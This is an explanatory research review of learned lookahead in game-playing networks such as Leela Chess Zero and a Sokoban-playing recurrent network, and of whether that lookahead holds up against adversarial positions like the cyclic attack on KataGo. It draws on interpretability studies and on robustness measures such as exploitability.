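# Is the lookahead learned by game-playing networks robust to adversarial positions?

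## What is learned lookahead, and what makes a position adversarial?

Learned lookahead is a neural network's internal representation of future moves in a game, where that representation affects the network's current move. Researchers have found it mainly in networks that play chess or Sokoban, a one-player puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The networks acquire it in training, and it works without the separate search programs that chess computers have used to look ahead since the 1950s.

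An adversarial position is one that somebody selects or constructs because a given player misjudges it. Such positions exist even for programs far stronger than any human. The best-known example is the cyclic attack, in which the attacker leads a Go program to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. Wang, Gleave and colleagues used this attack against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

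It is hard to tell whether learned lookahead is robust to adversarial positions, partly because the evidence comes from different systems. Studies of lookahead examine chess and Sokoban networks running without search, while the Go attacks beat complete programs that combine a network with search. A result about one kind of system does not necessarily hold for the other.

### The rules that matter

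In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

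An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can capture it by filling its outside liberties and then playing in the eye, its last liberty. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured this way, because an opposing stone played in one eye would have no liberties, while the group would still have a liberty in the other. A group without two eyes may still survive by capturing the stones around it first. Judging whether a group is safe therefore requires predicting future moves.

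Chess players often use "move" to mean a pair of turns, one by White and one by Black; a half-move is a single turn. Work on lookahead usually counts half-moves, so "the third move" means the first player's second turn. A sacrifice gives up a piece for something worth more later. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, use a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. This sequence is the puzzle's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. A player who stops calculating after two half-moves sees only a lost knight, because the checkmate comes on the third.

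### Game trees and how a program searches them

All the ways a game can continue form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and finished games are the tips. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*), so there are about 27,000 possible sequences of three half-moves and more than 700 million of six.

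For decades, the standard way to search such a tree was minimax, which looks as far ahead as time allows, scores the furthest positions, and works back on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Plaat (2026) stresses in *Learning to Play* that minimax tries every move because a harmless-looking move can lead to a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, instead samples the tree and deliberately leaves moves out, and it worked much better in Go.

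A modern program uses a neural network to decide what to leave out. Most later programs copy the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind built and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a number that estimates the result of the game. The part that produces the probabilities is called the policy network and the part that produces the estimate is called the value network, though the two share most of their layers. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass.

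MCTS builds its tree one position at a time. Each step, or visit, starts at the root and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The program adds that position, runs the network on it once, and carries the value estimate back up the path, updating the averages along the way. On the way down, at every position, it follows the move with the highest score under the PUCT rule:

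Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average of the value estimates the search has collected below the move, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of visits to the current position so far, n is the number of those that continued to this move, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. A move scores well if its average value is high, or if the policy network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits at the root.

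A small invented case shows what the rule can do to a sacrifice. Suppose a player has two legal moves. The policy network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.99 and the sacrifice 0.01. The quiet move keeps returning a Q of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, the search assumes 0.3 for a move it has not tried, and c is 1. The quiet move then takes every visit until √N has grown large enough to lift the sacrifice above it, which happens after about 580 visits. Cut the sacrifice's probability to 0.001 and it takes about 42,000. AlphaZero ran 800 visits per move in training, enough to reach the sacrifice in the milder case and far too few in the other, however good the move was. (Programs differ in what they assume about untried moves. KataGo starts from the average value of the position above and subtracts a penalty.)

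Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the visit counts approximate the solution to an optimization problem that favours moves with high Q but penalizes departures from the policy network's probabilities. The weight of the penalty falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, so a program plays more or less what its policy network suggests after a few visits and relies on Q after many.

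But Q itself is mostly an average of value-network estimates. Silver and colleagues see this as an advantage, because errors in single positions tend to cancel when the search averages over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error up to the root. Errors cancel only when some estimates are too high and others too low. If the value network makes the same mistake in every position of a subtree, the average contains it too.

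### Training by self-play, and planning paid for in advance

AlphaZero starts from random weights and learns only from games against itself. In each game MCTS picks the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the program has two targets for every position in it: the share of visits that the search gave each move, written π, and the final result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

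(z − v)² − π · log p

where v is the value network's estimate and p the policy network's list of probabilities. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing.) The first part pulls the value towards the result of the game, and the second pulls the policy towards the visit counts. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets. For chess, AlphaZero went through 44 million games in this way. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, follows the same recipe, and so, with additions that speed up learning, does KataGo.

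The policy network is thus trained to match the result of a search. A network that did this perfectly would give in one forward pass the answer that the search took 800 visits to find. This is amortized planning, in which the computation needed to work out a move happens during training, so the network can answer immediately when it plays.

How far this can go is an empirical matter, and Ruoss and colleagues tested it with a different teacher. They used Stockfish 16, a strong search-based chess engine, to score the moves in positions from 10 million human games, about 15 billion scores in all, and trained networks to predict them. The largest reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, with no search at all. Memory cannot explain this, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained. Yet the network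 still fell short of its teacher. The same study rated AlphaZero and Leela with and without their search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With MCTS (400 visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

The first figure is a rating from a tournament among the programs, and the figure in brackets is the share of 10,000 chess puzzles solved. Search adds 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's, which roughly measures the planning that the networks did not learn in training. The middle column slightly overstates what the networks can do without search, because choosing a move with a value network alone requires scoring the position after each legal move, which is already a search one half-move deep.

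### Lookahead inside the network and search around it

Amortized planning does not imply learned lookahead, because a network could reproduce many of a search's answers by recognising patterns on the current board. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which is often a good move. A network could identify the fork from its geometry without representing anything that happens afterwards. Amortized planning concerns when the computation for planning is done, not how the network chooses a move, so showing learned lookahead requires evidence from inside the network.

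Jenner and colleagues ran Leela's policy network for one forward pass per position, with MCTS switched off, and found that it represents later moves of the principal variation and depends on them for its output. They do not claim that it does so in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the behaviour varies strongly between positions, and that in some the network looks up to seven half-moves ahead.

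Explicit search, which runs outside the network, differs from learned lookahead in ways that matter for robustness. It applies the rules of the game exactly, and when it reaches the end of a game, it scores the result by those rules instead of estimating it. It can also run longer when a position requires it, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, 15 in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. According to *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), a paper on how long a program should plan before it acts, the network quickly estimates which actions look promising but never checks that estimate, while MCTS uses computation to check it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to simulate their surroundings, concludes that a search at decision time can recover from the network's errors in unfamiliar situations. That is a reasonable expectation, but the search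 takes both its candidate moves and most of its scores from the same network.

### Positions and players built to find errors

Whether a position is adversarial depends on the player. Jenner and colleagues, for example, kept only puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela got wrong and the full network got right. This selection makes the puzzles adversarial for the small network but, if anything, the reverse for the full one. Evidence of lookahead on these puzzles is therefore a poor guide to positions chosen because the full network fails on them.

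A constructed position may also be one that no real game would reach. An adversarial policy avoids that objection because it plays legal moves from the start of the game. It is a player trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim, and doesn't need to play well against anyone else. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the victim is a fixed program, and the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights. They also wanted to rule out wins that come simply from training a stronger player, so they took a circle of results as the sign of a genuine exploit. The cyclic attack produced such a circle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

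Such circles cannot show up in an ordinary rating. Ratings like Elo summarise results against a pool of opponents, so they measure average-case strength. Worst-case strength is the result against whichever opponent does the most damage, and its standard measure is exploitability. For a player π,

exploitability = v\* − v(π, b(π))

where v\* is the value of the game, meaning the result a player can expect when both sides play perfectly, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π scores against that best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and average over the two sides of the board. On that scale v\* is 0.5. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and a player that loses every game to its best response has the maximum, 0.5.

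Nobody can compute the best response in Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any adversary that beats the victim gives a lower limit on the victim's exploitability. If the adversary wins 90% of games, playing each colour equally often, the victim scores 0.1 and its exploitability is at least 0.4.

Timbers and colleagues point out a weakness in this measure. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly the better player. They therefore suggest measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, adopt this idea by treating the computation an attacker needs as one measure of robustness.

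### Why self-play ought to remove weaknesses, and why it may not

A program trained by self-play should arguably have few weaknesses. Its opponent is always as strong as it is and always trying to win, so any weakness should make it lose games until it learns better. In theory, this process stops only at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

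For some idealised procedures, this has been proved. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly adopts the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that the players' average strategies then converge to an equilibrium in two-player games of this type, a result that dates from 1951. However, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially.

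Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, analysed a procedure closer to AlphaZero's and identified what it needs to converge. Exploration must reach a representative set of positions, the search must bring the estimates closer to perfect play wherever it runs, and the learner must extend those improvements to unvisited positions. They proved that a version with random exploration, MCTS and a simple nearest-neighbour learner meets these conditions. In a game whose positions vary along d dimensions, the number of steps needed to guarantee an error below ε grows roughly as (1/ε) to the power d + 4, and no method can do much better in general. With ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies that number by about 16,000.

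Real self-play only partly meets these conditions. AlphaZero plays its current network against itself rather than computing a best response to its past behaviour, so its training data come from the kind of game it already tends to play. It adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root, so it sometimes tries unlikely moves. But its Go network learned from 21 million games, a tiny fraction of those the rules allow, and its play in all others depends on generalisation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning discourages exploration, and that the program can settle on a way of assessing groups that works when it plays itself but fails badly elsewhere. Grill and colleagues identify a related problem in the search. The policy network learns from visit counts, which improve only for moves that the search has tried at least once. If the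 network gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never try it, and the training data then contain nothing to correct the network.

Wang and colleagues expect a program to find easily discovered exploits during self-play and learn to resist them. If so, its remaining weaknesses should lie in positions that its own games rarely reach, and an adversary that learns from the program's losses has a reason to steer play towards them.

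### Four places where a failure can sit

When a program plays a losing move, we cannot tell from the result alone what went wrong. For example, a player could miss the knight sacrifice on g6 in four different ways.

The network may not look ahead at all in this position. If so, its computation does not represent the rook's move to h4, and it rates the knight move by its appearance, as leaving a piece where a pawn can take it. This could happen in any unusual position, because lookahead in Leela varies so much between positions.

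The network may also look ahead but misjudge the resulting position. It might represent the rook on h4 but not detect that the king has no escape. In Go, it might correctly predict a fight between two groups but be wrong about which of them runs out of liberties.

In an override, the network computes the right move internally but outputs another because a different learned preference outweighs it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports this in Leela's policy network, where the competing preference is for safe play. Better lookahead would not help in such a case, since the lookahead has already found the right move.

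All three are faults of the network. The last possibility, which applies only to complete programs, is that the explicit search never examines the right move because it has a limited number of visits and the PUCT rule allocates them to other moves.

In a complete program, one of these failures can cause another. If an override lowers P for the winning move far enough, the search doesn't explore that move, and an error in the network's last layers looks like too little search. More visits would eventually bring the move into the tree, but whether the program played it would depend on the value network, which might misjudge the positions that follow.

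## What evidence shows that game networks look ahead internally?

Researchers test for learned lookahead by examining a network's activations, the numbers it computes between the input position and the output. They read these numbers, or they erase or replace them and check whether the move changes. The most detailed evidence comes from Leela's policy network in chess and a small network that plays Sokoban, both run without explicit search.

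### Choosing puzzles that call for lookahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that pattern recognition alone would not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a principal variation of at least three half-moves. They then compared the Leela network they wanted to study, which has 109 million parameters, with Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with 390,000.

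A puzzle stayed in the dataset only if the small network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10% and the large network gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which made the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. Most of the others were excluded because they were too easy for the small network.

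These filters favour sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% in the original collection.

Leela is convenient to study because it is a transformer, like most language models, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. At the end, it scores each move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would similarly store future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

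### Swapping activations between two positions

Their main method was activation patching, which uses two versions of a position. The clean version is the puzzle itself, and the corrupted version is almost identical, except that the winning move no longer works. The researchers run the network on both, copy the activations of one square at one layer from the corrupted run into the clean run, and let the clean run continue. If the probability of the winning move drops, the network needed information held in that square at that layer.

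What the test detects depends on the corrupted version. If a new enemy pawn attacked the square where the first move lands, the move would be bad for an obvious reason, and patching would mostly pick up simple pattern recognition. To avoid such obvious changes, Jenner and colleagues tried a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as removing a pawn or shifting a bishop. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network's rating of it. From these they chose the one that altered the small network's output least.

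In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, White later gives checkmate with the rook on h4. The corrupted version of the puzzle differs from the clean one only on h6, so patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, as expected. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, even though the first move doesn't involve it and the rook lands there only two half-moves later. In the late layers, the effect shifts to g6, from which the network computes the score of the knight move. Information seems to pass from the changed square to the square of the future checkmate, and from there to the square of White's first move.

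The same sequence appears across all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would reduce the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

For comparison, they excluded the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, then looked for the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses whichever square matters most in each puzzle.

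### How a later move reaches the first

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information must pass between the squares of those two moves. In a transformer, this happens through attention heads. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information one square receives from the other. With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 weights, and the Leela network has 360 heads.

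Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In about 30% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. They then ablated this weight, meaning they set it to zero to see how the output changed. Removing this one weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

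Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Some link squares a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishops or rooks. The researchers blocked information flowing out of the third move's landing square only in heads that matched the piece making that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose solution continued beyond the third move. Doing the same in heads for other types of piece had little effect, so the edit probably didn't just damage the network.

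The last test used a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe predicted the square where the third move would land, and it was right in 92% of puzzles held out from training. A probe can sometimes learn to solve a task by itself, so Jenner and colleagues also trained one on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it reached only 15%. Probing alone shows that information is present in a network, and the patching and ablation results show that this network uses it.

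Together these tests are strong evidence that learned lookahead exists, but they don't show that it is reliable, because the set includes only puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues reasonably chose these puzzles because, when the network fails, it may be looking ahead along a different line, and researchers wouldn't know which future squares to examine. But this choice excludes any puzzle that Leela solves internally but answers wrongly. The 92% figure applies only to nearly forced lines, so it doesn't mean that Leela looks ahead to the third move in 92% of all positions.

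Even within this favourable set, the results are generally weaker in puzzles where the opponent does not capture on the square the first move went to. In those puzzles, zeroing L12H12's single weight does less damage than zeroing its other 4,095. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by which half-moves share a landing square. In puzzles labeled 112, the first two half-moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, as in the sacrifice on g6. In puzzles labeled 123, all three land on different squares. Head L12H12 is important for 112 puzzles and much less so for the other types. No single head has a strong effect on 123 puzzles.

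Puzzle types also differ at the fifth half-move. In puzzles labelled 11223, the opponent captures the piece that made the third half-move, and the fifth is played to a different square. Patching that square has a strong effect. In 11233, the fifth half-move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved, and patching its square has almost no effect. Patching the seventh half-move's square has a small effect, and a probe predicts that square only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven half-moves is near the network's limit.

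The head L12H12 responds to the same pattern of a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether at half-moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at several depths, as one would hope of a general method of looking ahead. However, the mechanism also depends on the kind of position. L12H12 is mainly active when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it does not. The network might therefore do little lookahead in positions whose solutions follow a rare pattern, though Cruz did not test this.

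The opponent's moves are harder to find in the network. Patching their squares has no significant direct effect, and Jenner and colleagues suspected that the replies in their puzzles were too obvious to matter. However, Cruz used probes to decode the replies from the activations with high accuracy, so the network does represent them. How it uses them remains unclear.

Cruz also asked whether the network follows more than one line. Only around 600 puzzles from a database of about four million were suitable, meaning that Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move led to a clear continuation. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if the network assesses both lines and the patch weakens one of them. The effects were small, though, and each group of puzzles contained only 36 to 111 positions.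 Cruz says the study cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### A newer Leela network, and a pawn that hides a checkmate

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used a different method to study BT4, a later and stronger Leela network. They trained substitute layers that break the network's activations down into thousands of features, with only 30 active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". The researchers could then switch features off and trace the effects through the network.

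One of their cases has the same key moves as the puzzle above, a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook checkmate on h4. While BT4 was choosing the knight move, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and other features carried this information back to g6. So two methods, applied to two versions of Leela, found lookahead in the same combination.

Lin and colleagues also compared the network's two most likely moves in many positions. They listed the 100 features that most influenced each move and found an average overlap of only 7%. The network seems to compute its candidate moves largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's results on alternative lines.

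BT4's accuracy declines with the length of the solution:

| Puzzle | Half-moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 3 | 97.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 5 | 89.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 7 | 77.6% |
| Mate in 5 | 9 | 70.7% |

Limited lookahead would produce a decline like this, but longer puzzles may also be harder for other reasons. The nine half-moves in the last row exceed the limit that Cruz found in the older network. Either BT4 looks further ahead, or a network can often answer correctly without following the line to its end.

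The position that reveals the most about robustness is one that BT4 gets wrong. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. White also has a pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues removed it, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn on the board and switched off the feature that detects it, the probability rose to 90.6%.

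The researchers traced the error to the network's assessment of defence. With the pawn on g2, the network represents White's queen as protected and White's position as stable, and it gives less weight to the immediate win. Too little lookahead depth cannot explain the error, because the win is only one half-move away. The researchers chose this single position as a case study, and BT4 solves nearly all mates in one. Still, the example shows that a detail irrelevant to the solution can completely change the network's answer.

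### A plan laid out on the Sokoban board

In Sokoban, researchers can read out something closer to a whole plan. In each level, the player must push four boxes onto four marked squares in an 8 × 8 area. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The network in these studies is the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has about 1.3 million parameters. Unlike Leela, it is recurrent, so it keeps an internal state from one move to the next. Before each move, it passes this state through the same three layers three times. Leela's training targets came from a search program, whereas the DRC learned only from rewards for placing boxes and solving levels. It had no simulator of the game or examples of planning.

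Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in this internal state. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained a probe to predict, from those 32 numbers alone, whether a box would later leave that square and, if so, in which direction. A second probe did the same for the player's movements. Both predicted far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed the information itself.

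When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow as the network ran, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also make the network form and carry out a different plan by editing its activations.

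Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of the plan in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Bush and colleagues had made their edits on 200 hand-built levels, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They then edited the network's state to change the probe's prediction of a box's direction, and checked whether the box went that way.

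The edits to box directions succeeded in 49% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have got a box stuck, which the network mostly avoided despite the edit. When the researchers tried all the alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the figure was 82.5%. Similar edits to the player's own direction succeeded in only 7% of cases, or 21% when a success in any direction counted. The network's plan therefore seems to consist mainly of what will happen to the boxes. When the edits stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

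### How the network builds and prunes its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the DRC's algorithm. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid that covers the board. They inspected all of them by hand and found 59 that hold the plan directly, which they call path channels. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move down. When they erased the memory in these 59 channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain the gap.

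The plan starts as small patches of activity next to the boxes and the targets. Filters called plan-extension kernels, which each cover a 3 × 3 block of squares, then copy this activity to the next square in the same direction. Some extend routes forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Weaker filters handle turns, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it. In effect, the filters encode how a push moves a box, which is part of the rules of the game.

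Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The filters that extend a route also carry this negative activity back along the route, erasing the last few steps until another direction can take over. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, they suppress each other and the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested the pruning by interfering with it. In one 20 × 20 level, the network erased a route that ran into a wall, back to an earlier junction, and replaced it with one that worked. When the researchers forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan was about to be pruned. It prevented the pruning in 85% of cases in the channels that store distant moves, and in 49% of cases in the channels that store the next few moves. Four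 other separately trained networks developed the same kinds of channels and filters.

This is a much fuller account than anyone has given of Leela, and it also exposes a shortcut. The DRC normally takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects first, but nothing in the plan represents length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one. Although a normal game would not begin with such a memory, the result shows that the network can choose well for a reason that holds only under the usual conditions.

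### Holding a plan and searching among plans

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish two abilities that are often both called "planning". A network holds a plan if a simple probe can read a sequence of future actions from its state and editing that sequence changes what the network does. A network searches if it generates several plans, possibly incomplete, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and picks the plan with the highest value.

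The distinction matters for robustness because a network that represents only one plan, without comparing it with others, has little protection if that plan is wrong. Searching gives a network a chance to reject the wrong plan, provided that its evaluations are sound.

By this standard the DRC clearly holds plans, but the evidence on whether it searches is mixed. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that it does not. The study found no value attached to each plan, and no correlation between how long the network needed for a level and how many positions A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. Bush and colleagues, however, thought that the growing routes strongly resembled a search from both ends at once.

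The 2025 study strengthens the case for search because it found competing routes active at the same time and a mechanism that selects between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now suggest that the strength of a route's activity works somewhat like an estimate of its value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. Whether this counts as search depends on how much an evaluation has to include. A route's activity is strong when the route reaches a target without hitting anything, which is a much cruder measure than AlphaZero's estimate of who will win.

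The case for search is weaker for Leela. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line per puzzle. Studies by Cruz and by Lin and colleagues found signs that the network handles several candidates at once, but neither identified the step that compares one line with another.

### Levels larger than those in training

The DRC trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer walls. Larger boards therefore test whether it learned a general procedure. The complete network can't run on them because its final part takes a fixed number of inputs, but the layers that build the plan can.

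In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part of the network with small probes that read the next move from the planning layers. On ordinary levels of medium difficulty, the probes chose the same move as the original network only 78% of the time, so some failures on larger boards may come from the probes rather than the plan.

On a public collection of levels, the modified network solved 221 of the 486 levels that were no larger than those in training (45%), 38 of the 203 that were larger in one dimension (19%), and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both (13%). The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The learned procedure therefore extends to levels larger than those in training, but its success rate drops steeply.

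A simpler test shows why, using levels in which a single route zigzags through long corridors. These levels require a long plan but no clever choices. The network solved them up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much extra thinking time it had. The 2025 study found that activity in the path channels fades as a route gets longer, and in large levels the plan never extended beyond 10 to 15 squares. The filters had become just strong enough for the distances on small boards.

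Taufeeque and colleagues could partly repair this without any retraining. They multiplied the weights that maintain and update the internal state by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of the level with the blocked route, where the original network had already failed at 30 × 30. On still larger levels the activity faded again. Stronger multiplication did not reliably help, because the plan could get stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic. (The paper is inconsistent about the 40 × 40 level. Its main text gives the successful factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck at 1.4.)

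Taufeeque and colleagues call these levels "simple and natural adversarial examples". They are adversarial in that someone built them to make this network fail. But they expose a weakness in planning over long distances, which an attacker limited to boards of the usual size could not exploit. The cyclic attack in Go, by contrast, works on a standard board with legal moves. A network could plan well at any distance and still be vulnerable to an attack like the one in Go, or it could fail on every large board and still be hard to fool on small ones.

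The 2025 paper also found that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes the DRC choose a different plan for reasons unrelated to the best solution. This is closer to what an attacker would look for. In Lin and colleagues' chess example, a pawn on g2 had a similar effect. Neither group searched systematically for such details or measured how common they are.

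## Why does a network that has found the winning move sometimes play another?

The lookahead tests on Leela used only puzzles that it solves, so they don't show what happens when it fails. The lookahead may break down in those positions, or it may work but be overridden by something later in the network. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, first posted in August 2025 and since revised, Sandmann and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in the policy network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, mostly running it without search. They conclude that Leela's lookahead often finds the winning move, and that a preference for safe play in the last layers then overrides it.

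### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14, and its move normally comes from the last. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, passes the activations of an earlier layer straight to the network's output stage. This gives the move probabilities that the network would produce if it stopped at that layer.

The lens has to be adjusted for Leela. In most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, and the output stage can be applied to that total at any point. Leela also rescales the total after every addition, so the total at an early layer is not in the form that the output stage normally receives. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. Some other versions of the lens train a small decoder to reproduce the network's final answer, but this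 would tend to hide any disagreement between layers, which the researchers wanted to detect.

Researchers checked that the readings were meaningful by having the layers play chess against one another. Layer 5 reached a rating of 993, layer 10 reached 1082, layer 13 reached 1670 and the full network reached 2268. Strength rises with depth, but most of the gain comes in the last few layers, and the middle layers play badly. A middle layer's ranking of the moves also has almost no correlation with the final ranking. Leela keeps reordering the moves until the end, rather than settling on one early and becoming more confident in it.

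Even in puzzles that Leela solves, its earlier layers can rank another move above the winning one. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 leads to checkmate with the rook on h4. At layer 4, the network gives a probability of 69.4% to a rook move that attacks Black's queen and 0.1% to the sacrifice. The sacrifice becomes the most likely move at layer 9 and ends at 70.7%.

### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles the winning move leads at some earlier layer and loses its lead by the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next move. The table compares the probability of the winning move in this puzzle and in the one with the knight sacrifice:

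| Layer | Knight sacrifice on g6 (solved) | Queen capture on f1 (forgotten) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 59.3% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 88.3% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 30.6% |
| 14 (output) | 70.7% | 5.8% |

In the forgotten puzzle, Leela's top-ranked move, at 37.0%, is to retreat the queen to c8. Leela's own value network gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing after that move.

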